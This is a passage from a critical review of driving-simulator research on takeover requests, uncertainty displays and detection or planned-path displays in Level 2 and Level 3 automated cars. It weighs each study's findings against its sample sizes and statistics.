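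People gave higher ratings when they received information, but abstract information did not improve their situation awareness on objective measures. People can therefore feel better informed without knowing more about the road. Elsewhere in the paper, Colley and colleagues write that highly abstract information made situation awareness worse. Designers need to know whether such information does harm or just doesn't help, but 25 people per version is a small sample for settling that.

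Adding sound did not improve situation awareness either, and people preferred the visual display alone. This result probably doesn't hold in a real car, because people in an online study are already looking at the screen.

The paper also describes an experiment in which Walch and colleagues added the alert "Fog" to the request. Even this short explanation made drivers take longer to take over, though they felt more comfortable.

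Xie and Yuan (2024), in *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*, tested richer explanations with drivers in a Level 3 driving simulator. Half of the 20 participants had driven for less than five years. After five minutes of automated driving, the car came to roadworks on a highway. With less than six seconds to a collision, a voice asked the driver to take over immediately, and the dashboard showed one of three sets of information. The first showed the car's surroundings, such as nearby traffic and the route. The second added an explanation of the system's behaviour and an analysis of the hazard ahead. The third also recommended an action. The three sets correspond to the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating).

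Each driver completed one round with each set. The success rate rose from 60% (12 drivers) to 80% (16) and then 90% (18). Average reaction time fell from 5.0 seconds to 4.5 and then 4.2, and the braking rate fell from 30% to 5%. Drivers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. According to Xie and Yuan, the recommendation clearly helped inexperienced drivers but added little for experienced ones, and one of the ten experienced drivers did not want to follow it. They conclude that experienced drivers should get the first two kinds of information and beginners should get all three.

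The gains look large, but Xie and Yuan report no statistical tests for them. A rough paired comparison of 12 and 18 successes gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on how many drivers succeeded with the first set and failed with the third. They also say they presented the sets in turn, but do not mention varying the order. If every driver saw the most detailed set last, practice at the same roadworks could explain part of the improvement. The evidence for the conclusion about experience is weaker still, because it comes from comparing two groups of ten.

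The reaction times are worrying in themselves. A driver who takes five of the six available seconds to react has one second left before the collision, and even the fastest average leaves less than two. In Eriksson and colleagues' experiment, drivers began steering after little more than two seconds. Xie and Yuan's drivers may have taken longer partly because they were reading the dashboard, but they reacted fastest when it showed the most information. A recommended action may let a driver skip the rest of the screen.

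Situation awareness also rose with the third set, mainly on questions about what would happen next. The researchers paused the drive before, during and after the takeover to ask these questions. A driver can answer them from a display that has just recommended an action, so a higher score doesn't prove that the driver had looked at the road and anticipated what would happen.

### Spoken explanations that are wrong a third of the time

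The recommendations in Xie and Yuan's simulator were meant to help and had no errors built in. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, deliberately gave some drivers false information. Thirty people with an average age of 25 drove a simulated Level 3 car with a small humanoid robot that spoke to them. The robot gave three pieces of information about an event. All three were accurate for 15 drivers, while one was false for the other 15, which made the robot 67% reliable for that group.

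Every driver tried two kinds of explanation. In the first drive, the robot described what was happening or what the driver should do and immediately added why. In the second, it gave only the description or instruction, and drivers could ask for more. Few asked often, and nine of the 30 never asked, so for many people the second drive just had less explanation.

Drivers took over after an average of 1.54 seconds when the information was reliable and 2.45 seconds when it was not. The difference is about 0.8 standard deviations and is statistically significant (p = 0.037). Reliability accounted for about 15% of the variation in takeover time. The type of explanation had no detectable effect (p = 0.91).

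Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers who had heard false statements looked for confirmation on the road before they acted. If so, the delay was partly due to sensible checking, and taking over faster on false information would have been worse. But at 90 km/h, the car travels 23 metres in 0.91 seconds. Drivers lose time checking explanations they have learned to doubt, and a plain beep would not cause that delay.

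The finding about the type of explanation should be read with care because of how the researchers measured time. They measured from the moment the robot finished saying "please take over" to the moment the driver switched off the automation. A long explanation before those words would therefore not add to the measured time, though it would take up time on the road. Colley and colleagues report that Kutchek and Jeon saw a few drivers wait for a warning sound to end before they took over, and the delay led to a simulated crash.

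Drivers could refuse a request, because the car would avoid the obstacle by itself to spare them an unpleasant crash. In the drive with full explanations, drivers of the reliable and unreliable cars obeyed about equally often. In the drive with less explanation, drivers of the unreliable car obeyed less often (p = 0.035). The researchers think full explanations, even partly false ones, kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the system's reliability.

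That would be a serious drawback, but the evidence for it is weak. Drivers refused only nine of 240 requests in the experiment. The drive with less explanation also always came second, so drivers of the unreliable car had already heard false statements during the first drive and may have become sceptical through experience. Trust ratings didn't differ with reliability or with the type of explanation. How often drivers obey also measures their reliance, not how well they handle the car afterwards. With the unreliable robot, drivers reached a top speed of 90 km/h after full explanations and 85 km/h after short ones. Taylor and colleagues think the explanations may have made these drivers overconfident.

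### A request on the wrong screen can go unseen

An explanation is useless if the driver doesn't notice the request. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested where to display the request in the first of two Level 3 simulator experiments in *Your Interface, Your Control*. The head-up version was an icon in the middle of the driver's view, not tied to objects on the road. The head-down version appeared on a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel. Drivers were searching for a letter shape or typing city names on another tablet when the request came, seven seconds before the car would hit an obstacle such as a crashed car or a roadblock.

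The 29 drivers received 232 requests, half on each display. They missed three of the 116 head-up requests and 15 of the 116 head-down ones. When they did respond, their average reaction times were similar, at 2.59 seconds with the head-up display and 2.78 with the head-down display. Gomaa and colleagues report a significant difference only when they count every missed request as a seven-second reaction, which widens the gap from 0.19 seconds to 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.06). Most of the wider gap comes from the 12 additional misses with the head-down display.

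Missed requests matter more than the averages, because a driver who never responds has not taken over. But the researchers describe the request as an icon and mention no sound. An approved Level 3 car must also use a sound or vibration, so it wouldn't depend on the driver noticing an icon on a tablet. A beep would probably have removed most of the head-down display's disadvantage.

Drivers also steered better after head-up requests. The average correlation between the car's path and an ideal one was 0.66 with the head-up display and 0.46 with the head-down display, where 1 would be a perfect match. Steering was calmer as well. The statistical tests treat the takeovers as independent observations although they came from only 29 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

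The head-up display's advantage also depended on the road. With each missed request counted as a seven-second reaction, drivers reacted 0.75 seconds faster with it in the city, where speeds were low. On faster rural roads, drivers reacted 0.42 seconds slower with it, though that difference was not significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless recommends head-down displays for hazardous events in low-complexity environments. In this experiment every event was hazardous and the city was the low-complexity environment, so the recommendation conflicts with the reaction times. Part of the confusion comes from the labels, because the researchers call the city the high-complexity environment in the second experiment.

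Most drivers (86%) preferred the head-up display. The request can also appear on the device the driver is already looking at. *Interaction design for nomadic devices in highly automated vehicles* (2016) describes a simulator experiment with 33 drivers on a motorway, in a car that needed them only as a fallback, as at Level 3. They took over better when the request also appeared on their own device. Drivers can see such a request without looking up, but a long explanation there would keep their eyes off the road.

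### Free lanes on the windshield, an icon on the dashboard

An experiment at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute included the third display missing from Lindemann and colleagues' comparison. In *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles*, Greatbatch, Dunn and colleagues (2023) put 21 people in a virtual-reality simulator of a Level 3 car, although they asked drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The car travelled at 55 mph (89 km/h) in the middle lane. Drivers counted letters on the centre console until a takeover request came five seconds before the car would hit an obstacle. Another car followed, and one sat in the left or right blind spot, so only one side was safe.

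One display coloured free lanes on the road green and blocked lanes red. Another showed the same lanes in a small bird's-eye view on the windshield that wasn't attached to the road. The head-down display showed a simple icon. Each driver completed 30 short drives that combined the displays with different sounds and steering-wheel signals. The pandemic cut data collection short in March 2020, and the researchers left the steering-wheel drives out of the analysis.

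| Measure | Icon, head-down | Bird's-eye view, head-up | Coloured lanes, head-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 2.03 s | 1.74 s | 1.60 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.06 s | 2.33 s | 2.51 s |
| Situation awareness score | 78.7% | 81.2% | 82.9% |

Drivers responded significantly sooner with both head-up displays than with the icon and kept a larger margin to the obstacle. The 0.42 seconds gained with the coloured lanes correspond to about ten metres at that speed. The two head-up displays did not differ significantly, so attaching the graphic to the road may have added little. Comparing either head-up display with the icon is not a fair test of location, because both head-up displays showed which lanes were free and the icon did not. A bird's-eye view on the dashboard would have allowed a fair test.

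Drivers chose the correct action in 84.4% of drives, and the final report found no significant effect of the display on that choice. The slides on *The Effects of Augmented Reality Head-Up Display Graphics on Driver Situation Awareness* (Greatbatch, Kim and Doerzaph, 2023) give a more favourable result, that the correct action was nine times as likely with the coloured lanes as with the icon. That can't be literally true, because drivers chose correctly in most drives. The figure is probably an odds ratio, which compares the number of correct choices per mistake. If drivers made three correct choices per mistake with the icon (75% correct), an odds ratio of eight would mean 24 per mistake with the coloured lanes (96% correct). The final report gives odds ratios of about eight, but their 95% confidence intervals run from just below 1 (no benefit) to more than 70.

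In some drives, a voice told drivers whether to turn left or right, which was the one fact they needed. Compared with a plain tone, this advice made no detectable difference to their response time, safety margin or choice. This counts against the idea that any request containing the missing fact improves the decision, though a spoken instruction takes time to hear and drivers had only five seconds.

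The displays did not significantly change situation awareness either (p = 0.13). Greatbatch and colleagues point out that the other cars' starting positions hardly varied between drives, so people could learn where to expect them. A driver who remembered that there was always a car behind would be scored as aware of it without having seen it. The experiment was therefore better suited to detecting differences in speed than in understanding.

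### Drivers take over before the time runs out

A longer time budget might leave room for a longer explanation. In their second experiment, Gomaa and colleagues asked 37 drivers to take over 4, 8 or 12 seconds before a Level 3 car would stop driving itself. The request used sound, text and a countdown. There was no obstacle ahead. Drivers could take over at any point in the countdown, and then drove by hand for 40 to 60 seconds.

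Drivers given 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over left an average of 1.3, 4.6 and 8.3 seconds unused, so they took over after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. Tripling the time budget delayed the takeover by only about one second. The researchers report that the budget had a very large effect on unused time (partial eta squared 0.93), but this effect is largely built into the measure, since someone who always reacts after three seconds will leave more time unused when the budget is longer.

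How early drivers took control is the more useful result for designing requests. Most of them would have done so before they finished reading a six-second explanation. The experiment did not reward them for waiting, but perhaps they would have waited if the countdown had come with something worth reading or if they had feared an obstacle.

Giving drivers more time to take over did not measurably change how much they looked at mirrors, signs and the speedometer either, though they felt more time pressure with four seconds than with twelve. In one analysis, about 7.5% of drivers' fixations were on the mirrors in fully manual driving and about 4% after a takeover. A separate test of the mirrors alone found no significant difference, so this is only weak evidence of a drop. If the drop is real, extra time alone doesn't restore the habit of checking the mirrors.

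### Why takeover time and situation awareness can diverge

A systematic review of 25 studies of cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road (Levels 3 and 4) found that augmented reality did not affect takeover time, but explanations improved situation awareness. Urgent sounds were consistently associated with short takeover times. Requests on the device the driver was using did not shorten takeover times, whereas the 2016 experiment with 33 drivers found that they improved takeovers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a driver can take over better without taking over sooner.

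The findings on augmented reality and explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of a takeover. A sound can prompt the driver's first movement, which ends the measured takeover time, before the driver has understood the scene. An explanation helps with what the driver does after that, as the carpet and arrow did. Better understanding can even lengthen the takeover time if the driver uses it to check a gap before moving.

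Augmented reality is a way of presenting information, and what it presents may not explain anything. A glowing outline on the windshield may explain far less than a sentence on the dashboard. Averaging results over several overlays can also hide effects in opposite directions. For example, Lindemann and colleagues' overlay slowed drivers who only had to change speed, while the Virginia Tech displays sped up the first response compared with an icon.

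The finding on situation awareness is less certain than the one on time because researchers measure awareness in different ways. If a review combines drivers' ratings of their own awareness with tests of what they noticed, part of the improvement it reports may be greater confidence, like the higher ratings in Colley and colleagues' study.

Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance but doesn't correct flaws in their design. The simulator experiments by Gomaa, Greatbatch, Taylor, Xie and their colleagues had 20 to 37 drivers each, with average ages between 25 and 34. Several changed the content and location of the request at the same time, or gave every driver the conditions in the same order. Only Taylor and colleagues deliberately gave drivers false information, and that information was spoken. The experiments therefore measure how much a correct picture on the windshield or dashboard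 helps drivers, but not how much a wrong one hinders them.

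## Showing how sure the system is

Overlays, voices and dashboard icons that come with the takeover request reach the driver when only seconds are left. An uncertainty display can warn the driver well before any request. If the car drives into fog and its estimate of its own reliability drops, the display can show the drop, giving a driver who is reading email time to look up and see where the other cars are. But a display that shows high confidence may encourage the driver to keep reading, even when the estimate is wrong.

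### Where an uncertainty value comes from

Uncertainty arises as the driving system collects data, processes them and produces an output, according to *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019). Fog affects data collection because its droplets scatter the pulses of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and make the measurements less reliable. During processing, the detection software typically gives each object a score, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian", which tends to be lower if the object is blurred or half hidden. The output may be uncertain because several future paths fit the data about equally well. A display can show this uncertainty separately, as Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) did for predicted trajectories in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*.

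Some warnings need no such estimate, because the car is approaching a limit its designers know. Suppose the steering can handle a sideways acceleration of at most 2.3 m/s². The acceleration in a bend is the speed squared divided by the radius, so a car at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) in a bend with a radius of 250 metres would need 2.5 m/s². The software can calculate this before the bend from a map and the current speed, and ask the driver to slow to 85 km/h, which would lower the acceleration to 2.2 m/s².

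A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that nine out of ten objects with a score of 0.9 are what the system takes them for. A detection score may not be calibrated, even if it looks like a probability. Developers can check by grouping thousands of detections by score and comparing each group's score with the share that are correct. Among 1,000 detections with a score of 0.95, about 50 should be wrong. If 200 are wrong, the system is right only 80% of the time and is overconfident. A driver who relied on the system in line with the displayed score would then rely on it too much, so calibrating drivers' trust depends on a calibrated score.

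A calibrated score can still be useless. If a system is right 99.9% of the time and shows "99.9%" at every moment, its score is calibrated but never gives the driver a reason to look up. To be useful, the score also has to drop more often before failures than at other times. It has to measure how likely a takeover is in the next minute rather than how certain the software is about one pedestrian.

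Calibration also holds only in conditions like those where the developers checked it. The software may give an unusual vehicle a high score for the wrong category. If it misses the vehicle, it has no detected object to give a low score to.

### A heartbeat that speeds up in fog

Kunze and colleagues at Loughborough University tested an uncertainty display with 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Half saw an animated heartbeat in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel, with the rate in beats per minute beside it, and the other half had no such display. The researchers chose a heartbeat because people's hearts beat faster under stress, and because small differences between facial expressions are hard to read.

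The heart rate depended on visibility rather than on an estimate from real driving software. It was 50 beats per minute when drivers could see about 1,000 metres and rose to 140 when they could see only 91 metres, with two levels in between. Each time it rose, the whole instrument cluster turned red for half a second.

The car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h), changing lanes and overtaking, while the fog thickened and cleared. Drivers searched for a blue letter or an S among other letters on a tablet in the centre console. After about 20 minutes, including 40 seconds in the thickest fog, the system issued a takeover request with a sound and a visual warning, and the automation switched off at once. A stopped vehicle was blocking the lane seven seconds ahead, and another car was passing on the right.

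Eye tracking showed that when the fog closed in, the share of time that drivers with the heartbeat spent looking at the road rose by about 22 percentage points compared with the clear stretch just before. The share spent on the search task fell by about the same amount. Drivers without the heartbeat could see the same fog but did not change how they divided their attention, apparently because they did not connect the fog with the car's reliability.

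Trust followed the same pattern. Drivers rated, as a percentage, how much they trusted the system to drive safely. Those with the heartbeat gave average ratings of 77% at the best visibility, 63% at about 700 metres and 43% at about 400 metres. The other group's ratings did not vary with the fog. The heartbeat did not raise trust overall, even in clear weather.

Kunze reports the experiment again in his doctoral thesis, with more detailed figures. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, gives these averages, except that the first row adds up the answers to four separate questions:

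| Measure | No display | Heartbeat | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the traffic | 49% | 68% | Yes |
| Perceived effort (7-point scale) | 3.7 | 5.5 | Yes |
| First steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | No |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | Yes |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.28 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² | No |

The most important result is the extra 1.1 seconds of minimum time to collision. The difference in when drivers made their first input could easily be chance, so the benefit probably came from what they did next, as it did with the carpet and the arrow. The estimate is rough because each of the 34 drivers took over only once. The researchers deliberately used a single failure because people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails.

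The evidence for a smoother takeover is weaker. In the journal manuscript, sideways acceleration was significantly lower with the heartbeat, at 1.64 m/s² against 2.45. The thesis reports a much smaller difference that is not significant. It also describes removing a value recorded 15 seconds after the request, when the driver had already passed the stopped vehicle. The result evidently depends on how the researchers processed the data, so it can't show that the heartbeat made drivers swerve more gently.

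The awareness result also needs caution. Midway through the drive, the researchers paused the simulation and asked which lane the driver was in, whether other vehicles were nearby, where they were, and how fast the closest one was moving relative to the car. Drivers with the heartbeat gave 46 correct answers out of 68, and those without it gave 33. The statistical test treats all 136 answers as independent, although each driver gave four. Most of the gain was in knowing the lane and noticing other vehicles. On relative speed, which a driver needs to judge a gap, nine drivers with the heartbeat were right, compared with eight without it.

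In the fog, a driver who looked up early could have seen the car passing on the right but not the stopped vehicle in the lane. At 70 mph, seven seconds is about 220 metres, more than twice the visibility. If the fog stayed as thick after the request, a driver who kept a constant speed would not have seen the stopped vehicle for another four seconds.

### Faces, bars and hazard icons

Two earlier simulator experiments had similar results. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), the instrument cluster showed a simple drawing of an uncertain face in unclear situations. Drivers did other tasks while a highly automated system drove, which comes closest to Level 3, though they had to cooperate with it to drive safely. Drivers who saw the symbol had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, and the data also suggested that they had better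 situation awareness and a better understanding that the system could fail. They also trusted the system more, whereas trust in the Loughborough experiment fell as the fog thickened.

Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, showed uncertainty as seven bars in the instrument cluster. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the bars spent longer on other tasks and looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but took over faster. Looking away for longer could be a benefit at Level 3, but Helldin's simulated car is Level 2 in today's terms.

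Kunze and colleagues argue that showing several levels of uncertainty is better than an on-off symbol because drivers can adjust their attention gradually. Drivers in their experiment responded in steps, trusting the system less and solving fewer search tasks as visibility fell. But the experiment compared a four-level display with no display, so it didn't test whether four levels work better than two. The drivers could also see the fog getting thicker, and may have adjusted to the fog itself once the heartbeat display had made them aware that it mattered.

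*Towards Trustworthy Automation* (Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2016) distinguished between showing the system's confidence and showing the reason for its doubt. Ten people in a simulated car comparable to Level 3 watched videos for three to five minutes at a time until a takeover request. The cause of each request was the end of a known route, a fixed obstacle such as roadworks, or an erratic vehicle. Two beeps and a visual timer announced the handover five seconds in advance. When there was an obstacle, the driver got control two seconds before reaching it.

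Each driver tried five versions of the screen. The plain version showed only the car's speed, who was driving, and the timer. One added a smiling, neutral or frowning face to show the system's confidence. Another added a general hazard sign near the problem, and a third showed the specific hazard, such as roadworks. The last combined the face with the specific hazard. Rezvani and colleagues ranked the specific hazard first, followed by the general sign, the combined version, the face alone and the plain version.

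The researchers conclude that showing confidence worsened drivers' experience and performance. That seems too strong, because the face alone still ranked above the plain version. There is clearer evidence of harm in the fact that adding the face to the specific hazard made the display worse. But clutter, which the researchers had expected to be a problem, may have caused this rather than the information about confidence. Ten drivers are too few to tell which.

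Timing may help explain the contrast with Loughborough. A frowning face meant that the car could not handle the situation and needed to hand over, but the timer already showed that a handover was coming. An icon of roadworks gave drivers information that the timer did not. The heartbeat reached its highest rate 40 seconds before the request, when drivers had no other warning but had time to look around. Showing the system's confidence may therefore be useful before a request, and showing the hazard's location may be useful after it.

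### Warnings about known limits at Level 2

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues at Renault and the University of Toulouse tested warnings about the limits of automation over a longer period. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (2023), 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 drove a simulator with Level 2 automation once a week for three weeks. Half had a basic instrument cluster. The other half also saw a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the car approached a limit, with an icon for the cause and a short instruction. When the automation suspended itself, these drivers heard falling notes and felt the steering wheel vibrate.

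The test drives at the start and end lasted 30 minutes each and contained 20 events, namely bends, traffic jams, stretches with worn lane markings and patches of fog. Four events, one of each kind, exceeded a limit, and the driver had to take back at least the steering.

The extra warnings helped drivers control the car only in fog. After the automation suspended there, drivers with the cloud were on average about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. (The article's text swaps the two groups, but its table and conclusion both put the cloud group closer to the centre.) The interface had no significant effect in bends, on worn markings or on the distance kept in traffic jams. With practice, both groups did better in bends and on worn markings by the last session.

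Worn markings were the hardest case. Even in the last session, drivers averaged about a metre from the centre of the lane with either interface. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide crosses the line when it is 0.85 metres off centre. When drivers had the cloud, they looked at the instrument cluster more often before these suspensions, but they did not steer measurably better afterwards.

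Knowledge didn't reliably lead to better driving either. Drivers with the cloud understood better that the automation could not handle every bend (6.2 out of 10 against 4.3), but they drove the bends no better. The instruction was visible for 20 seconds before a bend but only three seconds before fog or worn markings, and the researchers think three seconds may have been too short to read it. They suggest that drivers in fog reacted to the cloud's colour and size, which can be noticed without looking straight at it. The experiment added the sounds and vibrations together with the cloud, so they could also explain the result.

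Trust rose by a median of one point out of ten between the first and last test drives with the extra warnings, and by zero without them. Monsaingeon and colleagues had predicted higher trust and treat it as a benefit. Since driving improved in only one of the four situations, the rise shows mainly that people found the extra warnings reassuring. Workload was also higher with the warnings (21.6 versus 16.2 out of 60), although it fell in both groups with practice.

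### The case for an early warning

Uncertainty displays are meant to help drivers who have learned to look away from the road because the car drives well for hours, which happens most when failures are rare. If failures tend to come in recognisable conditions, such as fog or roadworks, a display can direct the driver's attention to the few minutes in which it matters. The driver can read for the rest of the journey, but during those minutes trusts the car less, looks up, and already knows where the other vehicles are when asked to take over.

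The Loughborough experiment supports each of these steps to some degree, since trust, gaze, knowledge of the traffic and the safety margin all differed between the groups, but it doesn't show that one step led to the next. Drivers who looked at the road and instruments more often also reported less trust. Distrust could have made them look up, or seeing the fog could have made them distrust the car. The sudden red flash on the instrument cluster could also have drawn their eyes without changing their trust.

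If the flash was enough, a carmaker could just prompt the driver to look at the road in poor conditions, instead of showing a percentage or a heart rate. An experiment with a third group that received only this prompt would show how much the uncertainty information adds.

Drivers in the experiment also could not use an early warning in the most direct way, by taking over before the system failed, because the simulator's software did not let them switch off the automation. When they saw the heart rate climb in thick fog, they could watch the road but could not slow down to give themselves more room to react.

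In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024), people used automated advice to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission. They used the advice more accurately when they got more insight into how the automation worked, but not when they got information about its confidence. Choosing a vehicle from a list differs from deciding when to look at the road, so this doesn't refute the more favourable driving results. It fits Rezvani and colleagues' finding that the reason for doubt is more useful than the amount.

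### How often a low-confidence signal precedes a failure

Suppose a carmaker adds an alarm that lights up whenever the system's confidence score falls below a threshold. Assume that the system fails and the driver has to step in during one minute of driving in 1,000, or about once every 17 hours. The alarm lights up before 90% of these failures (its hit rate) and during 2% of the minutes without a failure (its false-alarm rate).

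In 100,000 minutes of driving there are 100 failures, and the alarm precedes 90 of them. It also lights up 1,998 times in the 99,900 minutes without a failure. So 90 of the 2,088 alarms precede a failure, which is 4.3%, or about one in 23. If *p* is the failure rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that precede a failure is *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on how often the car fails and where the designer sets the threshold:

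| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that precede a failure | Failures without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 minutes | 90% | 2% | 4.3% | 10% |
| The same car with a stricter threshold | 60% | 0.2% | 23% | 40% |
| One failure in 10,000 minutes | 90% | 2% | 0.4% | 10% |
| One failure in 20 minutes | 90% | 2% | 70% | 10% |

A stricter threshold makes the alarm more believable, but the alarm then misses four times as many failures. If the car were ten times more reliable and the alarm stayed the same, only about one alarm in 220 would come before a real failure. The last row has about the same failure rate as the Loughborough drive, one failure in 20 minutes. At that rate, most alarms would be right, and drivers would have good reason to take them seriously. In a real car with rare failures, an equally good alarm would almost always go off without a failure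 following, so the laboratory results probably overstate how strongly drivers would respond after months of use.

An alarm that is right one time in 23 can still be useful. When it sounds, the chance of a failure in that minute is 4.3%, compared with 0.1% overall and about 0.01% when there is no alarm. If the driver looks at the road for five seconds after each alarm, the 23 looks take less than two minutes for each failure that the alarm precedes. If each alarm required a full takeover, the driver would have to take control 22 times unnecessarily for each of those failures. Low precision is therefore easier to justify for a quiet display that prompts a look than for a takeover request.

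Drivers don't judge alarms by such calculations, however. *Unnecessary alarms* reports four simulator studies by Kass of alarms in potential collision situations. A conventional forward collision alert relies on physical measurements such as time to collision, but drivers judged afterwards whether they had needed help by how dangerous the situation had seemed. This could be a particular problem for uncertainty displays. Drivers can see fog, so they may accept an alarm it causes. But if dirt on a sensor causes the alarm, they see a clear road and can't tell the alarm from a false one unless the display gives the reason.

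### Checking the display, and trusting it when it is wrong

The heartbeat took up attention that could have gone to the road. Drivers looked at it for 12% of the 40 seconds before the request, or nearly five seconds. Even in clear weather, they solved fewer search tasks than the other group because they kept checking for a change. Drivers complained afterwards about this checking. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep doing it over longer use, especially if the car performed well. They also cite Large and colleagues, who found that drivers who monitored such a display for a long time missed changes on it.

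In later experiments, Kunze tried to remove the need to check the display. Kunze reports that a display drivers could perceive without looking straight at it needed fewer glances and less effort than the heartbeat, and kept the benefits for trust and driving. Showing uncertainty separately for different functions of the car increased workload again. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes three designs for Level 3 drivers whose other task is also on a head-up display. The designs are meant to guide drivers' gaze back to the road when the system becomes less certain.

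An easier display will not help if the estimate behind it is wrong. If the software overlooks a stationary truck in clear weather, a displayed heartbeat based on visibility or detection scores would stay at 50 beats per minute until the crash. Falsely reassuring the driver in this way may be worse than showing no signal.

Whether the display reduces crashes overall depends partly on its hit rate, the share of failures that a low-confidence signal precedes. Suppose drivers without a display avoid a crash in 70% of failures, and drivers who get the signal first avoid one in 90%. If the signal precedes nine out of ten failures, drivers with the display avoid a crash in at least 81% of all failures, even if they crash every time the signal is missing. If it precedes six out of ten, the display reduces crashes only if drivers avoid one in more than 40% of the failures without a signal. If it precedes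 three out of ten, they must avoid one in more than about 61% of those failures.

An overall hit rate can also hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. An alarm might precede nearly every failure caused by fog or a blocked camera but almost none caused by an object the software overlooked. Drivers would learn to trust the display from the first kind of failure and then rely on it for the second. Evaluations should therefore measure the hit rate separately for each kind of failure, including those the system did not notice and developers have to find in recordings afterwards.

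In the Loughborough experiment, the only failure came when the displayed heart rate was at its maximum, so the experiment didn't test how drivers respond when the system fails while the display shows full confidence. Studies in which people never take over can't test this either. In one from 2025, 50 people watched real driving videos with uncertainty graphics twice a day for three days, and their trust and feeling of safety rose over time. That would be welcome if the graphics were accurate, but none of these viewers had to act on a wrong one. Testing a failure at full confidence would be most useful with Helldin's drivers, who looked away for longer when they had the bars.

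## Showing detections and the planned path when the system misses a hazard

An uncertainty display gives no warning when the software has missed a truck, but a display of the system's detections or planned path may still reveal the mistake. A driver who sees a truck on the road but no box around it on the display, or a planned path that runs straight into it, can conclude that the car will not brake. The system doesn't have to detect its own error for this to work, but the display has to match what the system has detected and plans to do, and the renderings in some cars may not.

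### How a faithful display can reveal a mistake

Silent failures are the hardest case for a display because nothing else prompts the driver to take over. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) attributes them to malfunctions, limits the system does not detect, and objects it fails to classify or misclassifies.

Drivers can be slow to respond to such failures. *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) found that drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. In a study by the German inspection company DEKRA (2024), a car drifted into the oncoming lane while its drivers were busy with another task, and none of them took over both in time and safely. A graphic on the windshield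 doesn't help drivers who are looking at something else, as they may be at Level 3, so the experiments below mostly concern Level 2.

A display of detections and a display of the planned path reveal different mistakes. Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead:

| Situation | Box around the pedestrian | Planned path |
|---|---|---|
| The system overlooks a pedestrian in the road | Missing | Runs through the pedestrian |
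| The system detects her but wrongly predicts that she will stop | Present | Runs through the pedestrian |
| The system overlooks a pedestrian who stays on the pavement | Missing | Clear |
| The system plans to stop, but the brakes fail | Present | Stops short of the pedestrian |
| A parked van hides the pedestrian | Missing | Runs past the van |

The planned path helps drivers spot more of the dangerous cases than detection boxes do, because it also reveals wrong predictions. It gives the driver something visible to react to, whereas a missing box is easy to overlook on a busy street. And if the software often fails to detect people who stay on the pavement, drivers will learn that a missing box usually doesn't matter.

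Neither display helps while the van hides the pedestrian, because a car working correctly would show the same picture. The driver detects the failure by comparing the display with the road, and so needs to see the pedestrian. Darkness causes a similar problem.

A path display must also show speed. A plain line along the lane looks the same whether the car plans to stop for a pedestrian or drive on. If drivers can't tell the difference, they either brake at every crossing or learn to ignore the line.

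### Six silent failures in a simulated city

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested both kinds of display in a simulated Level 2 car. The 48 drivers were 23 to 42 years old and knew driver-assistance systems from their own cars or said they were familiar with them. Each drove with one of four versions of a simulated augmented-reality display, either by day or by night, so only six drivers used each combination of display and lighting.

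One version had no overlay. Another drew coloured boxes around detected objects and added text labels. The boxes were blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights. A third drew the planned path as a green line covering the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area showing the stopping margin. The fourth combined the boxes and the path.

On a loop through the city, each driver met six silent failures, in which no warning sounded. Three hazards were in plain view (a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out and a construction zone). The other three were hidden at first. One was a pedestrian behind an advertising board, though the driver could see the board from about 60 metres away. During a failure, the display left out the box that should have been there, showed a path that ran into the hazard, or did both.

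The researchers created the failures by driving the route themselves, recording it and adding the graphics frame by frame. This guaranteed that the display matched the failure. It also avoided the flickering boxes and harmless omissions that real detection software can produce.

A takeover counted as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake beyond ten per cent of its travel in the roughly ten seconds before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so Wang and colleagues measured whether drivers intervened and how early, but not whether they avoided the hazard.

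The distinction matters because many interventions came late. The average lead time, the time left when the driver took over, was 1.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of nearly a second. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 0.87 seconds without braking. Some of the successful takeovers would therefore probably have ended in a crash unless the driver steered clear.

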